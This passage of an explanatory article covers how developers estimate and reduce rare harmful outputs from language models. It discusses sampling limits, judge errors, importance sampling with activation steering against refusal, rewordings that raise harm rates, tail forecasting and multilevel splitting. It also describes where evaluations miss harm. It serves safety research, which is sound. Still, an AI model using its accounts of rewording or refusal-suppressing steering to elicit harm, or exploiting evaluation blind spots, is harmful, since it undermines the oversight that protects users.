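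A group's mean cost can still meet the budget when a small share of its answers are severely harmful. Suppose questions about chemistry make up 2% of all prompts, and the policy answers one in twenty of them dangerously, which gives the same 0.1% of dangerous outcomes as before. If a dangerous answer has a cost of +20 and any other answer has a cost of −12.5, the group's mean is −10.9, well within a budget of 0.

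Smaller groups leave less room for this, but they are harder to measure. In a random sample of 4,000 prompts, a group that makes up 0.1% of prompts would have about four. If its costs had a standard deviation of 10, HC-RLHF's test would add about 8 points to the sample mean. With 400 prompts written or collected for that group, the test would add only about 0.6. Requiring statistical confidence is more useful here than it was for the overall mean, because the uncertainty is large and the average covers only the prompts that need protection.

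A developer could also put a CVaR limit on each group. In the chemistry example, the worst 5% of the group would be exactly the dangerous answers, with an average of +20, compared with −11.85 for the worst 5% across all prompts.

This depends on assigning prompts to the right groups. A request for a poison recipe may be part of a prompt for a detective story. If the classifier labels it as fiction, any harm from the response counts against the fiction budget, where thousands of harmless stories can offset it.

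## Can an evaluation find severe harm on rare prompts?

An evaluation can find severe harm on rare prompts if it includes enough of those prompts, but a random sample of ordinary size usually doesn't. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast the worst cases from milder ones, and developers have built separate tests for particular rare kinds of prompts. Neither approach helps with a kind of request that nobody has thought of or come across.

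### What a test without failures rules out

Suppose a policy gives harmful answers at a rate r. Evaluators draw n prompts independently from those that users send, and sample one answer to each. The chance that they see no harmful answer is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper limit on the rate:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model gives no harmful answers on 2,000 prompts, its rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.15%. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that when the true rate is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the sample mean is almost always zero. It then can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a trillion.

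If a kind of prompt makes up a share p of the total and the policy answers it harmfully with probability q, a test of n prompts yields npq harmful answers on average. If p is one in 10,000 and q is 88%, the probability of a harmful answer to the rare prompt in the earlier example at λ = 1, a test of 2,000 prompts yields 0.18 harmful answers on average and has an 84% chance of yielding none. Evaluators would need about 34,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. If users send ten million prompts a day, the same policy gives about 880 harmful answers daily.

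If evaluators collected the 2,000 answers from only 20 prompts, 100 for each, the average number of harmful answers would stay the same, but the chance of including any prompt of the dangerous kind would fall from 18% to 0.2%.

Mistakes by the judge can also outnumber the real failures. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would raise about 20 false alarms in the test of 2,000. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Judges are also less consistent than such a test. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 wordings of the instructions to a single judge model and reports that the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek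 V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. For rare failures, people would have to recheck everything the judge flags and a sample of what it passes.

### What to report beside the mean

Suppose an evaluation runs two models on 1,000 prompts, 40 of which are about drug doses. Model A gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on every prompt. Model B gives a harmful answer half the time on 20 of the drug-dose prompts and never on the other 980 prompts, so both models have a mean harm rate of 1%.

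| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm rate | 1% | 1% |
| Harm rate on the median prompt | 1% | 0% |
| Share of prompts with a harm rate above 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Harm rate on the worst prompt | 1% | 50% |
| Harm rate on questions about drug doses | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of a harmful answer in five tries at the worst prompt | 5% | 97% |

The two models differ in every row after the first. If a developer published these figures, or preferably the whole distribution of per-prompt harm rates, readers could see whether harm was concentrated. The breakdown by kind of prompt also shows where to look for the cause.

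These figures require several answers to each prompt, which the experiments on offsetting didn't collect. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging a prompt by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three answers per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment. Samples of that size are enough to notice prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with, but far too small to detect rare harmful answers. If 1% of the answers to a prompt are harmful, a sample of ten would miss the harm about nine times in ten.

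The result for the worst prompt needs extra care because chance affects it most. With 100 answers per prompt, Model A's worst prompt would probably get five or six harmful answers, although its true rate of harmful answers is 1%. Evaluators can correct for this by sampling fresh answers to the prompts that looked worst.

### Harmful answers that appear after thousands of tries

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss by checking only one answer per request. They took 313 harmful requests from the benchmark StrongREJECT, without added tricks to get past safety training, and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five models. For comparison, they generated one "greedy" answer per request, for which the model always picks the most probable next token.

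| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe with one answer per prompt but differ by ten points with 10,000. The last column doesn't show how often each prompt produces a harmful answer, because a prompt with one harmful answer counts the same as a prompt with 5,000.

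False alarms could inflate that column. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would put 63% of requests there through false alarms alone. But only 17.9% of requests were there for Olmo-3-7B, so if false alarms are equally likely on every request, the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. The judge may make more errors on other models' refusals, but errors probably don't explain most of the results.

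Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues estimate the harm rate by importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it away from refusing. The copy, with response probabilities q(y|x), produces k answers, and the estimate for the original policy π is

(1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · π(yᵢ|x)/q(yᵢ|x)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the copy gives a particular harmful answer 10,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000. The estimates from 1,000 such answers mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. The method needs access to the model's weights. It can also come out too low if the copy seldom gives the sort of harmful answer that the original would give.

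Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B was one in 5,000, but for the worst of the 25 rewrites it was 45%. A low harm rate on one test prompt is therefore weak evidence about other prompts that ask for the same thing.

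They then used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst harm rate among the other 70%, and reported that the predictions were reliable. If they split the rewrites at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request had versions in both groups. The result would then be about predicting harm on new wordings of familiar requests, which is useful but much easier than predicting it on unfamiliar requests.

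### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment. They first measure a per-prompt harm rate h(x), which they call the elicitation probability, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln h(x))

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

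ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a harm rate of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% a rate of at least 10⁻⁴. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6. The forecast harm rate is then about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000. Evaluators can make this forecast even if no test prompt has produced a harmful answer in ordinary use, as long as they can measure the small probabilities.

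The method was tested on Claude models, using 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest harm rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual rate 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model.

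Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a one-line recipe for chlorine gas, because it can be calculated directly from a model's output probabilities. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and were right about whether the highest rate would exceed 50% in three out of four cases.

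Each misuse forecast concerned requests for a single substance, so the worst prompts were more effective versions of the others, and the extrapolation depends on this similarity. If one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase and always gets a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing it. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary prompts and provide no evidence of the dangerous phrase. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and leave changes in that distribution to later work.

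### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton study a problem closer to harm on rare prompts. Their models always output the most probable token, so only the choice of prompt is random. The "failure" is an arbitrary token that the model outputs for very few prompts.

The researchers tested transformers of one, two and four layers on eight distributions of random token strings. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

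Some of the methods search for prompts that make the token more likely, then reweight the results as in importance sampling. Another method splits the model's internal activations on each of n prompts into two parts and recombines the parts in all n² ways, as if they were independent. Its estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the token, so it doesn't need to search for a prompt that triggers the failure. Searching worked better in these experiments, and both approaches beat the best constant guess, which stood in for plain sampling.

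Wu and Hilton are still interested in estimates that don't require finding an example of the failure, because some failures may be too hard to find. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Their experiments are far from practical use, though. The failures were single tokens, which a developer could filter out, and each token in the prompts was chosen independently.

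Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also found that in this setting search methods often estimate a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. An evaluator looking for catastrophic failures may accept overestimates, but one with a limited budget for investigating alarms may not. Parulekar and Liu's own method, multilevel splitting, reaches the rare event in stages. If 10% of samples pass the first of four thresholds, and 10% of the samples that pass each threshold also pass the next, the final event has a probability of one in 10,000, although no stage involves an event rarer than one in ten.

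Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to models they can access only through prompts and answers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. But they measure overlong or repetitive output, not harm, and they define the prompts using another model's vocabulary. They warn that the probabilities are for comparing models, not for predicting behaviour in deployment.

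Length is also unusually well suited to splitting, because a prompt that gets a long answer is a step towards one that gets a very long answer. There may be no such steps for harm if one change of wording turns a flat refusal into a full recipe. A cost model could supply intermediate scores, but the model's errors would then affect the estimate.

### Training on answers the model rarely gives

The same sampling ideas can help to remove rare failures. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model happens to produce it, so progress slows as bad answers become rare. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to produce those answers on purpose. Their method, RePULSe, aims for answers in proportion to

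π(y|x) · exp(−k · R(x, y))

with k above zero. This favours answers that have a low reward but that the policy might still give. Training then lowers their probability while ordinary reinforcement learning keeps up the average reward.

In a toy experiment, a small model continued "This man is a" with two tokens. Ordinary methods quickly reduced the probability of swear words and then stalled, whereas RePULSe kept reducing it with almost no loss of average reward. Zhao and colleagues also tested RePULSe on models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, using 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. On held-out prompts, it gave a better trade-off between average return and the share of very low-reward answers, even with half as many policy updates. However, RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, and its advantage shrank or disappeared when training stopped well before convergence.

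RePULSe searches for rare answers to the prompts it is given, not for rare prompts. A kind of request with one example among the 20,000 prompts still appears only once per pass, although the model can now learn more from that example. Like the methods that rely on a cost model, RePULSe also can't correct bad answers that score well.

### Measuring a rare group on its own

OpenAI's October 2025 report is a real case of a developer measuring small groups separately. The table gives the size of three groups in ChatGPT's traffic and the share of test answers that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted, before and after an update to GPT-5:

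| Possible signs in the conversation | Weekly users | Messages | Fell short before | Fell short after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 73% | 8% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 23% | 9% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 3% |

These changes would barely have affected an overall average. If the model failed on real messages about suicide as often as in the test, the update would have cut these failures from 0.0115% to 0.0045% of all messages. A random sample of 2,000 messages would contain about one such message, while OpenAI's test had more than 1,000 such conversations.

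Failure rates in actual use are probably lower, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong. It warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. For real traffic it gives only relative improvements, of 65% to 80%, so readers can't work out how many people still got a poor answer. Automated graders scored the tests, and clinicians who rated answers separately agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The rates also don't measure severe harm, since an answer that falls short may be merely clumsy.

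Someone had to define these groups before anyone could measure them. OpenAI already tested for suicide and self-harm, but it didn't add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models until this report.

### Kinds of prompt that nobody included

Evaluators can rely less on their own imagination by testing on what users actually send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue that most evaluations before release have too little coverage and use unrepresentative prompts. They take the opening part of de-identified conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next response. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5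 models.

Replaying conversations picks up kinds of request that no benchmark author thought of, but sample size still limits how rare a failure it can detect. A secondhand account, *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), gives the lowest detectable rate as one occurrence in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times in a billion messages. Someone also has to recognise the harm in the new response. In a later post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over several messages or hidden in an otherwise ordinary exchange.

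Past conversations also can't include requests that people will make only once a more capable model is available, or attacks invented after its release.

If traffic stays the same, the Good–Turing method roughly estimates how much a sample has missed. The chance that the next prompt belongs to an unseen kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of prompts in the sample. If evaluators sort 10,000 prompts into kinds and 120 kinds have a single example, about 1.2% of future prompts will be of kinds missing from the sample, or 120,000 a day if the model receives ten million prompts daily. This figure depends on how finely the evaluators sort the prompts, and it doesn't show how the model would answer the missing kinds.
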